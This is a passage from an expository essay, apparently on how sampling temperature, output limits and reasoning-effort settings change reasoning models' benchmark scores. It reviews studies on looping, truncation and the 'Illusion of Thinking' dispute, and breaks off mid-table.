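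Compression had heavily damaged these models, though. At the usual precision and a temperature of 0.6, the larger one scored 93.0% on MATH-500 and the smaller one 92.4%. Compression lowered the larger model's score by 28 points, and sampling recovered at most a few of the points it had lost under greedy decoding. Sampling made almost no difference to the smaller model, which looped on nine responses out of ten either way. Alimaskina and colleagues did not run the uncompressed models greedily, so their experiment doesn't show how often uncompressed Qwen3 would loop under greedy decoding.

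Panthi and colleagues found the problem by accident in an uncompressed model. Their benchmark asks a model to edit pasted text and checks whether the model wrongly includes a comment the user typed underneath. Of 1,500 calls to MiniMax M2.5 at temperature 0, 27 returned nothing because the model repeated the same paragraph of reasoning until it reached the provider's limit of 32,768 or 65,536 tokens. When they reran those 27 calls at the recommended temperature of 1.0, 25 finished. The other two looped in three separate attempts.

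This suggests that sampling helped, but the comparison isn't quite fair, since only the failed calls were retried. Some of them might also have finished if retried at temperature 0, because greedy decoding through an API is not perfectly repeatable. It is also unknown how many of the 1,473 successful calls would have looped at temperature 1.0.

Marking all 27 empty responses wrong would lower the model's score by at most 1.8 points. However, the failures were concentrated on a few tasks, including one coding task that failed under every condition tested, so the drop could be larger on a small benchmark that happened to include those tasks.

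Because Panthi and colleagues reran the failures, their MiniMax score also mixed two temperatures. They labelled the affected responses and checked that excluding them did not change the direction or significance of any comparison. Without those labels, a reader would have assumed that the whole score came from greedy decoding.

### How much temperature changes scores

Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 usually has little effect on the accuracy of non-reasoning models. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024), an early test cited by La Rosa, found no effect in this range on multiple-choice problems. The more recent study of APIs and chatbots mentioned earlier found that changing temperature and top-p made a difference of at most 1.6 points.

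The evidence on current reasoning models is thinner. In the test described earlier, Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, a reasoning model, at high effort, but changed the prompts as well as the temperature. Even a statistically significant difference would not have shown which change caused it.

Averages can hide differences between models. *The Good, the Bad, and the Greedy* (Song and colleagues) found, according to La Rosa, that the gap between greedy and sampled scores on reasoning benchmarks varies by model. A small check in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) seems to show this too. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% under greedy decoding to 60.0% at a temperature of 0.6, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the help of DeepSeek's R1 rose from 95.0% to 97.2%.

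The two results are compatible with the theory that sampling helps reasoning models and hurts ordinary ones, but they would also be unsurprising if temperature had no effect on either model. Each test had only 60 questions, so Llama's fall amounts to four questions and the other model's rise to little more than one. The benchmarks also differed, with Llama solving mathematics problems and the other model solving planning puzzles, on which its score was already nearly perfect.

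*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured both average scores and the spread between repeated runs. It tested GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, using three multi-step procedures that call the model repeatedly. The tasks were arithmetic puzzles, college science problems and sonnets. Temperature made only a marginal difference to the average scores. The spread between runs at 0 was about as wide as at 0.7, and in several cases wider.

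They conclude that token sampling cannot be the main source of the variation, and suggest that the provider's infrastructure and randomness in the procedures may be responsible. Their description of temperature 0 as fully deterministic token selection is too strong for a commercial API. When a procedure calls the model many times, small numerical differences in any of those calls could change the result. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who chose greedy decoding to avoid repeated runs would not have got a stable score here. The result comes from one small model inside elaborate procedures, so it may not apply to a reasoning model that answers questions directly.

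La Rosa's is the most careful of these experiments. It covers 13 open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, all with reasoning turned off, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The main runs used the same software, prompts, questions and output limits. Each model answered 50 questions from MMLU-Pro and 50 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, three times each.

Twelve of the thirteen models kept their accuracy when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.0, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro (averaged over versions compressed to different degrees). When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10.

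The six models that collapsed mostly stopped finishing their answers. In each, the share of MMLU-Pro responses that hit the output limit or contained no recognisable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share with a completed wrong answer did not rise. La Rosa had another model, Claude Fable 5.1, examine a sample of responses. Among the sampled Llama 3.1 responses that hit the limit, all those generated at temperature 1.3 had turned into nonsense, while all those at 0.7 were still coherent. A higher output limit might let the coherent responses reach an answer, but it would not help the nonsensical ones.

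Compression doesn't seem to explain the collapse, because Llama 3.2 3B lost 37 points on MMLU-Pro in the main software and 36 when La Rosa reran the test in a different engine with uncompressed weights.

The same experiment shows when an unreported top-p setting matters. Top-p, min-p and similar rules are called truncation sampling, which is unrelated to a response being cut off. At 0.7 and 1.0, La Rosa compared four such rules with plain sampling on six models that had kept their accuracy. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, although the data could not rule out a gain of up to 9. But for Llama 3.1 8B at 1.0, two of the rules added about 11 points on MMLU-Pro. At 1.3, every rule improved every model La Rosa tried it on whose accuracy was collapsing. So omitting top-p from a report that gives a normal temperature probably matters little, unless the model was already losing accuracy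 at that temperature.

These results are limited partly because the 50 MMLU-Pro questions were the first in the file and were all about business. A second set, no larger than the first but drawn from every subject, again showed a much larger drop for Llama 3.1 than for the two models it was compared with. The experiment also provides little evidence about reasoning models. La Rosa tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and saw a 10-point drop on MMLU-Pro, but on only 25 questions.

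### Why a shared temperature is not neutral

Using one temperature for every model looks like the fairest option, because everyone gets the same number. But temperature divides the scores that a model produces, and different models produce scores on different scales. Suppose model B's token scores are always c times model A's. Then

`exp(c z_i / T) = exp(z_i / (T / c))`

and B at temperature T has exactly the same probabilities as A at temperature T/c. If c is 2, running both models at 1.0 is equivalent to running two copies of A, one at 1.0 and the other at 0.5. Real models don't differ by a single constant like this. Still, training can make a model's probabilities sharper or flatter, so the same temperature can mean a different amount of randomness.

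Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, show what this can do to a comparison. Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are:

`H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i`

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. In the earlier example with token scores of 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.83 at T = 1 and 0.44 at T = 0.5 (using natural logarithms). Training a model to reduce its entropy therefore has an effect similar to lowering the temperature, but it changes the model's weights rather than a sampling setting.

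Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in this way for ten steps on a single problem, repeating the training with 16 random seeds. They then measured its average score on four mathematics benchmarks at various temperatures. The average fell steadily as the temperature rose, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning often did better at higher temperatures. A comparison at a shared low temperature would therefore favour models trained like Gao's, and one at a shared high temperature would favour those trained with reinforcement learning.

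They suggest that entropy training concentrates probability on tokens that are already likely and mostly correct, so sampling any token other than the most likely one tends to hurt performance. In their account, reinforcement learning moves useful tokens from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, where greedy decoding still never picks them. The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis directly. The training method is also unusual, so although the result is evidence that models can respond to temperature in opposite ways, it is weaker evidence that two commercial models will.

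La Rosa's results suggest how large the effect could be in an extreme case. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro, while Qwen3-4B's score barely changed. Testing both models at 1.3 instead of 0.7 would therefore shift the gap between them by almost 39 points in Qwen's favour. Few people evaluate at 1.3, but 1.0 is common, and Llama had already lost 8 points at that temperature. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) also warns that decoding choices can change how reasoning models rank.

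### The case for each choice

Greedy decoding avoids the problem of scale because the most probable token stays the same whether a model's token scores are halved or doubled. It therefore applies the same rule to every model, and evaluators don't have to agree on a temperature. It also takes little compute if the evaluator accepts a single run. It is a reasonable choice for a model that gives short answers without reasoning first, although the benchmark score still reflects only one path per question.

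Greedy decoding is a poor choice for reasoning models. It can penalise a model for looping at a setting that its developer advises against and few customers would use. The penalty differs between models, so it can distort the gap between their scores. Readers can gauge the effect from the share of responses that were empty or reached the output limit. If that share is 1%, looping can't explain much of a ten-point gap. If it is about 25%, as it was for the compressed Qwen3-32B, the benchmark is partly measuring how prone each model is to looping under greedy decoding.

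The main advantage of a shared temperature is that nobody can choose a flattering value for one model. It is also easy to check, and in La Rosa's tests a shared value between 0.7 and 1.0 did little harm to all but one model. It suits studies that don't aim to rank models, such as a test of whether a new prompt helps several of them. It is less suitable when developers recommend values as far apart as 0.15 and 1.0, because any compromise will be closer to one developer's recommendation. Where an API fixes or ignores the temperature, an evaluator may be unable to match it.

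Vendor-recommended settings are usually the best choice for comparing reasoning models. They reduce the risk of a model getting stuck in a loop and test each model roughly as its developer expects people to use it. When the recommended temperatures differ, the gap in scores might come from the settings, but if each model is near its own best setting, giving both the same temperature would make at least one of them worse.

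A better objection is that developers choose the recommended temperatures and may choose them by benchmark score. Suppose a developer tries five temperatures that are equally good, and random draws move each score by a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the five will score about 2.3 points above average by luck alone. That advantage should disappear when somebody else reruns the model at the recommended temperature with new random draws. If the temperature is really better for the model, the advantage would remain, which seems fair because users can apply the same setting. The objection is therefore much stronger against scores that developers publish than against an independent evaluation that uses their recommended temperature.

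Some models have no recommended temperature, and the original advice may be wrong for a modified copy. La Rosa's results suggest that a proposed temperature can be checked by running a few dozen questions at that temperature and at a lower one, then comparing how many responses hit the limit or end without an answer in the requested form. This check doesn't need an answer key, and large changes in these rates between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3 identified all of the models that collapsed.

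## Output limits and answers that are cut off

A response that hits its output limit usually scores zero, whether the model was stuck in a loop or two lines from the right answer. Models that reason at length are most at risk, because the reasoning comes first and the answer last. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on training reasoning models, the cutoff tends to happen when an evaluator copies a limit from a setup for non-reasoning models, where it was plenty, and the reasoning model uses it all before reaching the answer.

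*Inference for Reasoning Models*, by the same author, measures the effect directly by changing only the output limit between runs. Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 GSM8K test questions under greedy decoding, apparently with its thinking mode off.

| Output limit in tokens | Accuracy | Responses cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
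| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

A limit of 256 tokens for word problems, unlike one of 8, might look reasonable to someone used to short answers, but it lowered the model's score by over 40 points. In a separate run with thinking mode on, the same limit cut off every response while the model was still reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4%. An evaluator who compared the two modes at this limit would conclude that thinking made the model much worse at arithmetic.

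Raising the limit does very little once nearly every response can finish. In the experiment mentioned earlier, going from 256 to 1,024 tokens fixed 197 of 512 answers, but going from 1,024 to 4,096 left the answer unchanged on 99.47% of the 1,319 questions. Of the seven answers that changed, none became right and one became wrong. The average response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens.

These thresholds come from one small model on easy questions, and they won't transfer to harder benchmarks, where responses can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Models also differ in how much accuracy they lose when they have too few tokens. *Broken Chains* (2026) gave four models between 10% and 70% of the tokens they needed on AIME problems. At 10%, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models solved no problems, while Grok still scored 83%. Gemini scored 17% with its reasoning cut short and 67% with no reasoning. The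 percentages would fit a test of only 30 problems, so the exact values are uncertain, but a gap between 0% and 83% is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Separating unfinished answers from wrong ones

If cut-off responses always score zero, a model's accuracy is the product of two rates:

`accuracy = completion rate × accuracy among completed answers`

Suppose model A completes 95% of its answers and gets 90% of those right, for a score of 85.5%. Model B completes 80% and gets 92% of those right, for a score of 73.6%. A leads by about 12 points, although B is slightly more accurate on the answers it completes. If a higher output limit let both models complete 98% and their accuracy among completed answers stayed the same, B would lead 90.2% to 88.2%.

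That calculation is too kind to B. It assumes that B would get 92% of its newly completed answers right, but models tend to run out of room on hard questions, where they are more likely to be wrong. The ranking depends on how well the models do on these answers:

| Accuracy on newly completed answers | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on the others (90% and 92%) | 88.2% | 90.2% |
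| 80% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| 60% | 87.3% | 84.4% |
| 30% | 86.4% | 79.0% |

The higher limit narrows the gap in every row, but B overtakes A only if both get at least 79% of the newly completed answers right.

Some evidence suggests that responses needing more tokens to finish are less accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) compared the lengths of right and wrong answers from 25 models, excluding truncated ones. Wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long as right ones, and 1.86 times as long for GPT-5, though two weaker models had clearly shorter wrong answers. Similarly, in the GSM8K runs, raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens let about 37 more responses finish but added only 15 correct answers. Some of the 37 may have been counted as correct before the limit was raised, so this comparison may somewhat understate their accuracy.

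A cut-off response can count as correct if the harness searches the unfinished text for an answer. At 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B finished only 40.8% of its GSM8K responses but scored 51.55%, so at least 18% of the truncated ones must have been marked right. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) measured this on the same benchmark. At a limit of 512 tokens, 99.0% of finished responses were correct, compared with 31.8% of truncated ones. With c as the completion rate, the general formula is

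`accuracy = c × (accuracy if completed) + (1 − c) × (accuracy if cut off)`

Two evaluators who test the same model with the same output limit can still get different scores if only one of them extracts answers from unfinished responses.

### Two models with the same score and different problems

Kaiser and colleagues applied the first formula to CogniLoad, a benchmark in which the model reads a long list of changes to people's clothes, location and so on, then answers a question about one person. They allowed 32,768 tokens for the prompt and response together.

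| Model | Accuracy | Completion rate | Accuracy among completed answers | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 98% | 95% | 6,897 |
| o4-mini | 76% | 98% | 78% | 6,232 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 77% | 97% | 14,416 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 72% | 92% | 14,332 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 100% | 50% | 4,383 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini have similar accuracy but fail for different reasons. Gemini hit the output limit on nearly a quarter of the questions and was almost always right when it finished, while o4-mini nearly always finished but was often wrong. Kaiser and colleagues call the Gemini models context-limited, and models like Qwen3-32B, which finish but make mistakes, logic-limited. A higher output limit could help context-limited models a lot but would do almost nothing for logic-limited ones.

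It is less clear how much a higher output limit would help Gemini 2.5 Pro. To reach GPT-5's 92%, Gemini would have to get about three quarters of its cut-off answers right. Its 97% on the questions it finished doesn't show that it could, because those questions were probably easier. Comparing that 97% with o4-mini's 78% would be unfair for the same reason, since the two figures cover different sets of questions. Comparing the models only on questions that both completed would be fairer, but would still leave out many of the hard ones.

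Some cut-off responses would not have finished at any limit. In several of the models that Kaiser and colleagues ran on their own hardware, truncated responses ended in highly repetitive text, which suggests the models were looping. Gemini's reasoning is hidden, so outsiders can't tell how often it looped.

Kaiser and colleagues describe "context-limited" as a property of the evaluation, not of the model. They chose 32,768 tokens to fit the smallest context window (the most text a model can handle at once) among the models they tested, although Gemini's window would have allowed more. The 75% score is the right one for a customer who will run the models with this limit, but it is misleading for a reader who wants to know which model reasons better.

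### Limits imposed by the provider

An evaluator can set a high limit and still get truncated answers, because the company that hosts the model may impose a lower one. This matters mostly for open models, which many companies host. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond. Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras allowed fewer, so Epoch AI dropped them from that evaluation.

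Output limits are easier to account for when they are known, but SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut responses off below the limit they advertised, even when Epoch AI had requested a higher one. AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks (through the OpenRouter service) returned some empty or unfinished responses that hadn't reached the limit. A few others hit a ten-minute timeout.

A paper can truthfully report a limit of 64,000 tokens even if the model could not generate that many. Two evaluators who report identical settings for gpt-oss-120B may also get different scores because they used different hosts. Providers fix faults like these over time, so Epoch AI's list is probably out of date. Any report on an open model should still give the provider and the date of the run.

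### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about output limits concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could vary. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles got big enough. Near that point the models also began to reason less, even though most were well below their output limits, which were 64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as evidence of a fundamental limit on how these models reason.

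One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment largely written by Claude Opus, objected that long Tower of Hanoi solutions don't fit within a 64,000-token output limit. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000. No model could have written out the longer solution within the limit, so a score of zero at 13 disks is not evidence about reasoning.

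However, the models failed at seven or eight disks. The eight-disk solution has 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is 4% of the limit. Lawsen's comment originally assumed that models write out the full list of moves again at each step of their reasoning, which would have put the ceiling at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes "well before these theoretical limits" and argues that the models chose to stop early. The evidence is a replication posted on Twitter in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long.

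Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move came early, at around move 40 with eight disks and usually within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves with ten. This seems to me the decisive point against the early-stopping explanation, because a model that just stopped writing early would leave a correct but unfinished list.

 They also dropped all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

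Two replications support Shojaee and colleagues on this puzzle. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran it with a 30,000-token limit, saw no truncation, and concluded that token limits were not the main constraint. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so no response had to be long. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. This study ran ten trials per puzzle size, on a model that the Apple team had not tested.

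Lawsen correctly objected to another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original paper had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. A higher output limit would not have fixed this flaw. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases, and replied that most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, and did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

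Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out themselves for hundreds of moves. When Shojaee and colleagues put the method in the prompt, the models they tested still failed at about the same number of disks as without it.

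Accuracy can fall sharply even without a token limit. If a model got each move right 99% of the time, it would solve the puzzle in 28% of attempts with seven disks, in 8% with eight, and almost never with ten. Real error rates weren't this steady. Claude got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

Sampling settings also affected the puzzle size at which the model collapsed. At temperature 0, DeepSeek-R1 failed completely at eight disks, but with sampling it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. In Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks, it collapsed at four blocks at temperature 0 and at 30 with sampling. Shojaee and colleagues cite these results to show that random draws did not cause the collapse. That is fair, but a reader who saw only the temperature 0 result for Blocks World would think the model far less capable than a reader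 who saw only the result with sampling.

### Finding cut-off answers and choosing a limit

Most APIs return a stop reason with each response, so an evaluator can count the responses that hit the limit. That count can miss responses that a provider cut short without reporting it, and it doesn't show whether a higher limit would have helped. To judge that, the evaluator has to check the lengths and read some of the responses.

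| What the logs show | Likely cause | Would a higher limit help? |
|---|---|---|
| Response stops at the limit while the reasoning is still progressing | Limit too low | Probably |
| Response stops at the limit after repeating the same passage | Loop | Rarely |
| Many responses end at the same length, below the requested limit | Provider's own limit | No, but another provider might |
| Model ends its response before giving an answer | Early stopping | No |
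| Empty response, error or timeout | Server fault or slow response | No, but a rerun might |

Early stopping is easy to mistake for truncation because both leave unfinished reasoning and no answer. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found incomplete reasoning in 55.1% of GSM8K responses from a fine-tuned version of Olmo-3-7B, but only 0.4% had reached the output limit, so raising it would have fixed almost none of the incomplete responses.

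Evaluators also differ in how they score answers that remain cut off. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) counted the 185 truncated responses among its 8,640 as failures and reported scores for the complete responses separately. *Seeking in Space* (2026) leaves a model out of the ranking for any setting in which truncation or an overfull context affected more than 15% of its responses. MathArena, a mathematics leaderboard, considers switching providers and rerunning the model when frequent truncation suggests that the provider limits output, according to *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026). *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) publishes each model's answer and truncation rates and treats a comparison as meaningful only if the answer rates are similar.

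The 15% rule is a sensible warning sign but too loose for comparing models with close scores. If cut-off answers score zero, a model with 14% of its answers cut off could score up to 14 points lower than it would with no output limit.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends choosing a limit by trying several on questions kept apart from the main test. The evaluator raises the limit until almost no responses are cut off and the score stops improving, then confirms the choice on other questions. The evaluator should check the limit again when the model, prompt or reasoning mode changes. When several models share one limit, it should be high enough for the model that writes the most, since a high limit adds little to the cost of running models that finish early. The exceptions are models that get stuck repeating themselves and models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash in the guessing game described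 earlier, whose reasoning grew to fill whatever limit was set.

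## Reasoning effort and thinking budgets on reasoning benchmarks

Most responses end well before they reach the output limit. Their length depends partly on the reasoning effort or thinking budget, which the evaluator either sets or leaves at the default. Turning this setting up can raise a score by more than ten points, make no difference or, occasionally, lower it.

### How effort levels and budgets work

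Developers disclose little about how effort settings work inside their commercial models, but OpenAI has explained more about gpt-oss, whose weights are public. According to the gpt-oss model card, the effort level is a keyword in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's question), and OpenAI trained the models to adjust how long they reason based on that keyword. A gpt-oss model set to high can therefore still answer an easy question quickly.

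With an open model, the evaluator's own software can enforce a numerical budget by counting tokens and ending the reasoning at the cap. It can also block the token that would end the response, which makes the model continue. Hariri and colleagues mention s1, a method from 2025, as an example of this "budget forcing". Some commercial models don't accept a numerical budget. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts its own reasoning to each request and takes no manual budget, so an evaluator can't give it the same 8,000 tokens as another model.

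Effort levels have no common scale across vendors, and the same name can refer to different positions in a model's range. High is the top level in gpt-oss, but GPT-6 Astra also has max. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro at off, low, high and max, and two Qwen models at off, low, medium and xhigh. The third setting is therefore "high" for DeepSeek and "medium" for Qwen.

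Running every model at its default doesn't solve this, because the defaults differ. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi et al., 2026) compared 61 models on medical benchmarks and ran the leading commercial ones at what it describes as the default settings. These were medium effort for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, high for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and no reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the benchmarks with checkable answers, Gemini had the highest win rate (a weighted measure of how often a model outscores the others) at 0.663, and Claude came fourth at 0.626. Running Claude without reasoning could account for some or all of that gap.

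Defaults also change between versions, as they did between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Gemini's may have changed too. Warner and colleagues list high as the default for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but when Grayzel ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default, it used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per response, compared with 10,400 at high. Either Google lowered the default or the service Grayzel used to access the model set a different one.

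### Effort requested, budget granted and tokens spent

In a paper, "reasoning budget" may mean the effort level requested, the maximum number of reasoning tokens allowed, or the number the model generated. These can be very different. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) ran several models on multiple-choice questions and recorded all three. At medium effort, its harness allowed every model 8,192 reasoning tokens, plus 4,096 for the answer. With these same settings, GPT-5.4 generated an average of 590 reasoning tokens per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 1,611, about 2.7 times as many.

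A model may still reason when asked not to. When Preet and colleagues requested no reasoning, GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of the questions, using an average of 1,369 tokens on each. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting that turned reasoning off. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 used zero reasoning tokens on every question, according to the logs, so Preet and colleagues estimated the effect of turning reasoning on from these two models alone.

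The requested effort level can also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120B on GPQA-Diamond at low, medium and high effort through several providers. On Amazon Bedrock, the model performed the same at all three levels because OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, had not given Bedrock the correct effort setting. An evaluator who used only this route would have concluded that effort doesn't affect gpt-oss's score.

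Grayzel's paper lists the same model, gpt-oss-120B, at "xhigh", again through OpenRouter, although gpt-oss officially has only three levels, the highest of which is high. Presumably OpenRouter or the host converted xhigh to high, but the label doesn't show whether this happened.

Reporting token counts would help in all of these cases. If a model uses the same number of tokens at low and high effort on difficult questions, the effort setting probably wasn't applied. When a report gives only the effort level, readers have to assume that it was.

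### Turning reasoning on and turning it up

Preet and colleagues used ten multiple-choice datasets with 4,348 questions in total, mostly on medicine, science and engineering. Each model answered each question once, at a requested temperature of 0.

| Model | No reasoning requested | Low (1,024 tokens) | Medium (8,192 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2% | 73.4% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5 | 56.2% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
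| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 68.1% | 70.2% |

The Claude row covers nine of the ten datasets, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. Going from no reasoning to medium effort added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Claude. Because the gain varies by model, a reader who knows only that one model had reasoning on and the other had it off can't correct the gap between their scores by subtracting a standard amount.

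The reasoning setting can also reverse a ranking. Llama 4 Maverick, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 63.6% on the same questions as GPT-5.4. That was 2.4 points above GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and 10.4 points below GPT-5.4 at medium effort.

Raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens had much less effect. It added 0.48 points for GPT-5, 0.57 for GPT-5.4, 2.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Preet and colleagues say they can resolve only differences of roughly 2 points or more between configurations, so the gains for the two OpenAI models may be noise.

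They describe an overall pattern in which scores rise steeply when reasoning is turned on and then level off. This fits GPT-5.4, which made nearly all of its gain at low effort, but not Claude. At low effort, Claude used 406 reasoning tokens per question and scored exactly the same as it had with none, so its whole gain came from the larger budget.

Preet and colleagues attribute the plateau to the models using only 7% to 20% of their budget at medium, since raising a cap can't help a model that isn't reaching it. This is a good reason to expect little improvement from budgets above 8,192 tokens on these questions, at least on average. The explanation is weaker for the step from low to medium, because the low budget was much tighter. Gemini used 1,611 tokens per question at medium, and no model's use rose by more than 788 tokens between the two levels. Gemini must therefore have used at least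 823 tokens per question at low, or 80% of its 1,024-token budget, so the cap probably restricted it on many questions.

The prompt may have exaggerated the benefit of reasoning. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 had to reply with only the letter of its answer, so it couldn't work through the problem in visible text. Preet and colleagues tested eight other models without reasoning turned on, which averaged 48.3% with the letter-only prompt and 52.7% when told to think step by step. The same instruction made no measurable difference on four models that were already reasoning. A step-by-step prompt might have recovered some of GPT-5.4's 12.74-point deficit, but Preet and colleagues didn't test this on GPT-5.4.

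Evaluation harnesses differ in whether they prompt the model to reason step by step. Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA-Diamond code shows that EleutherAI's prompt ends with "Let's think step by step", while the prompt OpenAI published with gpt-oss contains no such instruction. Two papers could therefore both report a model with reasoning off even though only one used a prompt with that instruction.

The mix of questions also matters. Only 30 of the 4,348 came from the AIME mathematics competition, and a large thinking budget might help much more on a benchmark made up entirely of such problems.

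### The same model on easy and hard tasks

Several groups have run gpt-oss at different effort levels, which shows how much the effect depends on the task.

Reasoning effort has the smallest effect on easy questions. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) tested both sizes of gpt-oss on six sets of problems written for people, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgements about causes. On arithmetic, the models used about as many tokens at high effort as at low. The difference was larger on tasks that needed longer reasoning, which suggests that the setting did take effect. But it was still modest, and accuracy hardly changed. An earlier study by Vankov and colleagues, which Hu and Wang cite, also found negligible effects on accuracy in five of the six tasks.

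Hu and Wang conclude that effort works as an upper limit on reasoning and that training largely determines how many tokens the model uses below that limit. A keyword in the prompt can't literally limit tokens, but their conclusion seems right in practice, because a model that can solve a problem in 100 tokens gains little from being allowed thousands.

On the medical benchmarks, Warner and colleagues found that more reasoning effort improved both sizes of gpt-oss on almost every dataset, though sometimes only slightly. On questions with checkable answers, the larger model's win rate was 0.577 at medium effort and 0.587 at high, placing twelfth and eleventh among the 71 configurations.

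The effect was much larger in Grayzel's experiment, in which models graded proofs for Olympiad problems. Each model saw the problem, a correct solution and the proof to be graded, and Grayzel measured how often its pass-or-fail decision matched a human expert's. For gpt-oss-120B, agreement rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at xhigh on a sample of 200 proofs.

The pass rates that Grayzel gives for the rest of the benchmark imply that human experts had failed 137 of these 200 proofs. A judge that failed every proof would therefore have scored 0.685, and gpt-oss-120B's 0.72 at minimal effort was barely better than that.

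Competition mathematics showed the clearest gain. Hariri and colleagues generated 80 responses from gpt-oss-20B at each effort level for each of 186 problems. At least one response was correct on 135 problems (72.58%) at low effort, 171 (91.94%) at medium and 174 (93.55%) at high.

High effort looks only slightly better than medium on this measure, but the measure allows a very generous 80 attempts. Hariri and colleagues also had another model choose one response per problem without seeing the correct answer. The chosen response was correct 58.06% of the time at low effort, 75.81% at medium and 81.72% at high. The gap between medium and high was 11 problems, up from 3 on the first measure. With so few problems, chance could still explain part of that gap, unlike the much larger gap between low and medium.

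About 16% of high-effort responses hit the limit of 81,920 tokens, compared with none at low effort, so high effort might have scored even higher with a higher limit. Many evaluators set a limit of around 32,000 tokens, which would have cut off more of the high-effort responses and might have erased their advantage over medium effort.

These results suggest that reasoning effort matters more as problems get harder, though Hariri and colleagues note that extra computation also does little on a benchmark so difficult that the model rarely finds a correct solution.

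### Different models on the same questions

Kang and colleagues tested whether models understand mock politeness, meaning polite words with a hostile purpose, using dialogue from a Chinese historical drama. In one scene, a character warmly congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant so soon, which everyone present knows is suspicious. The researchers ran three models at four settings each on the same 791 items.

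| Model | Off | Low | High (DeepSeek) or medium (Qwen) | Max (DeepSeek) or xhigh (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 61.1% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
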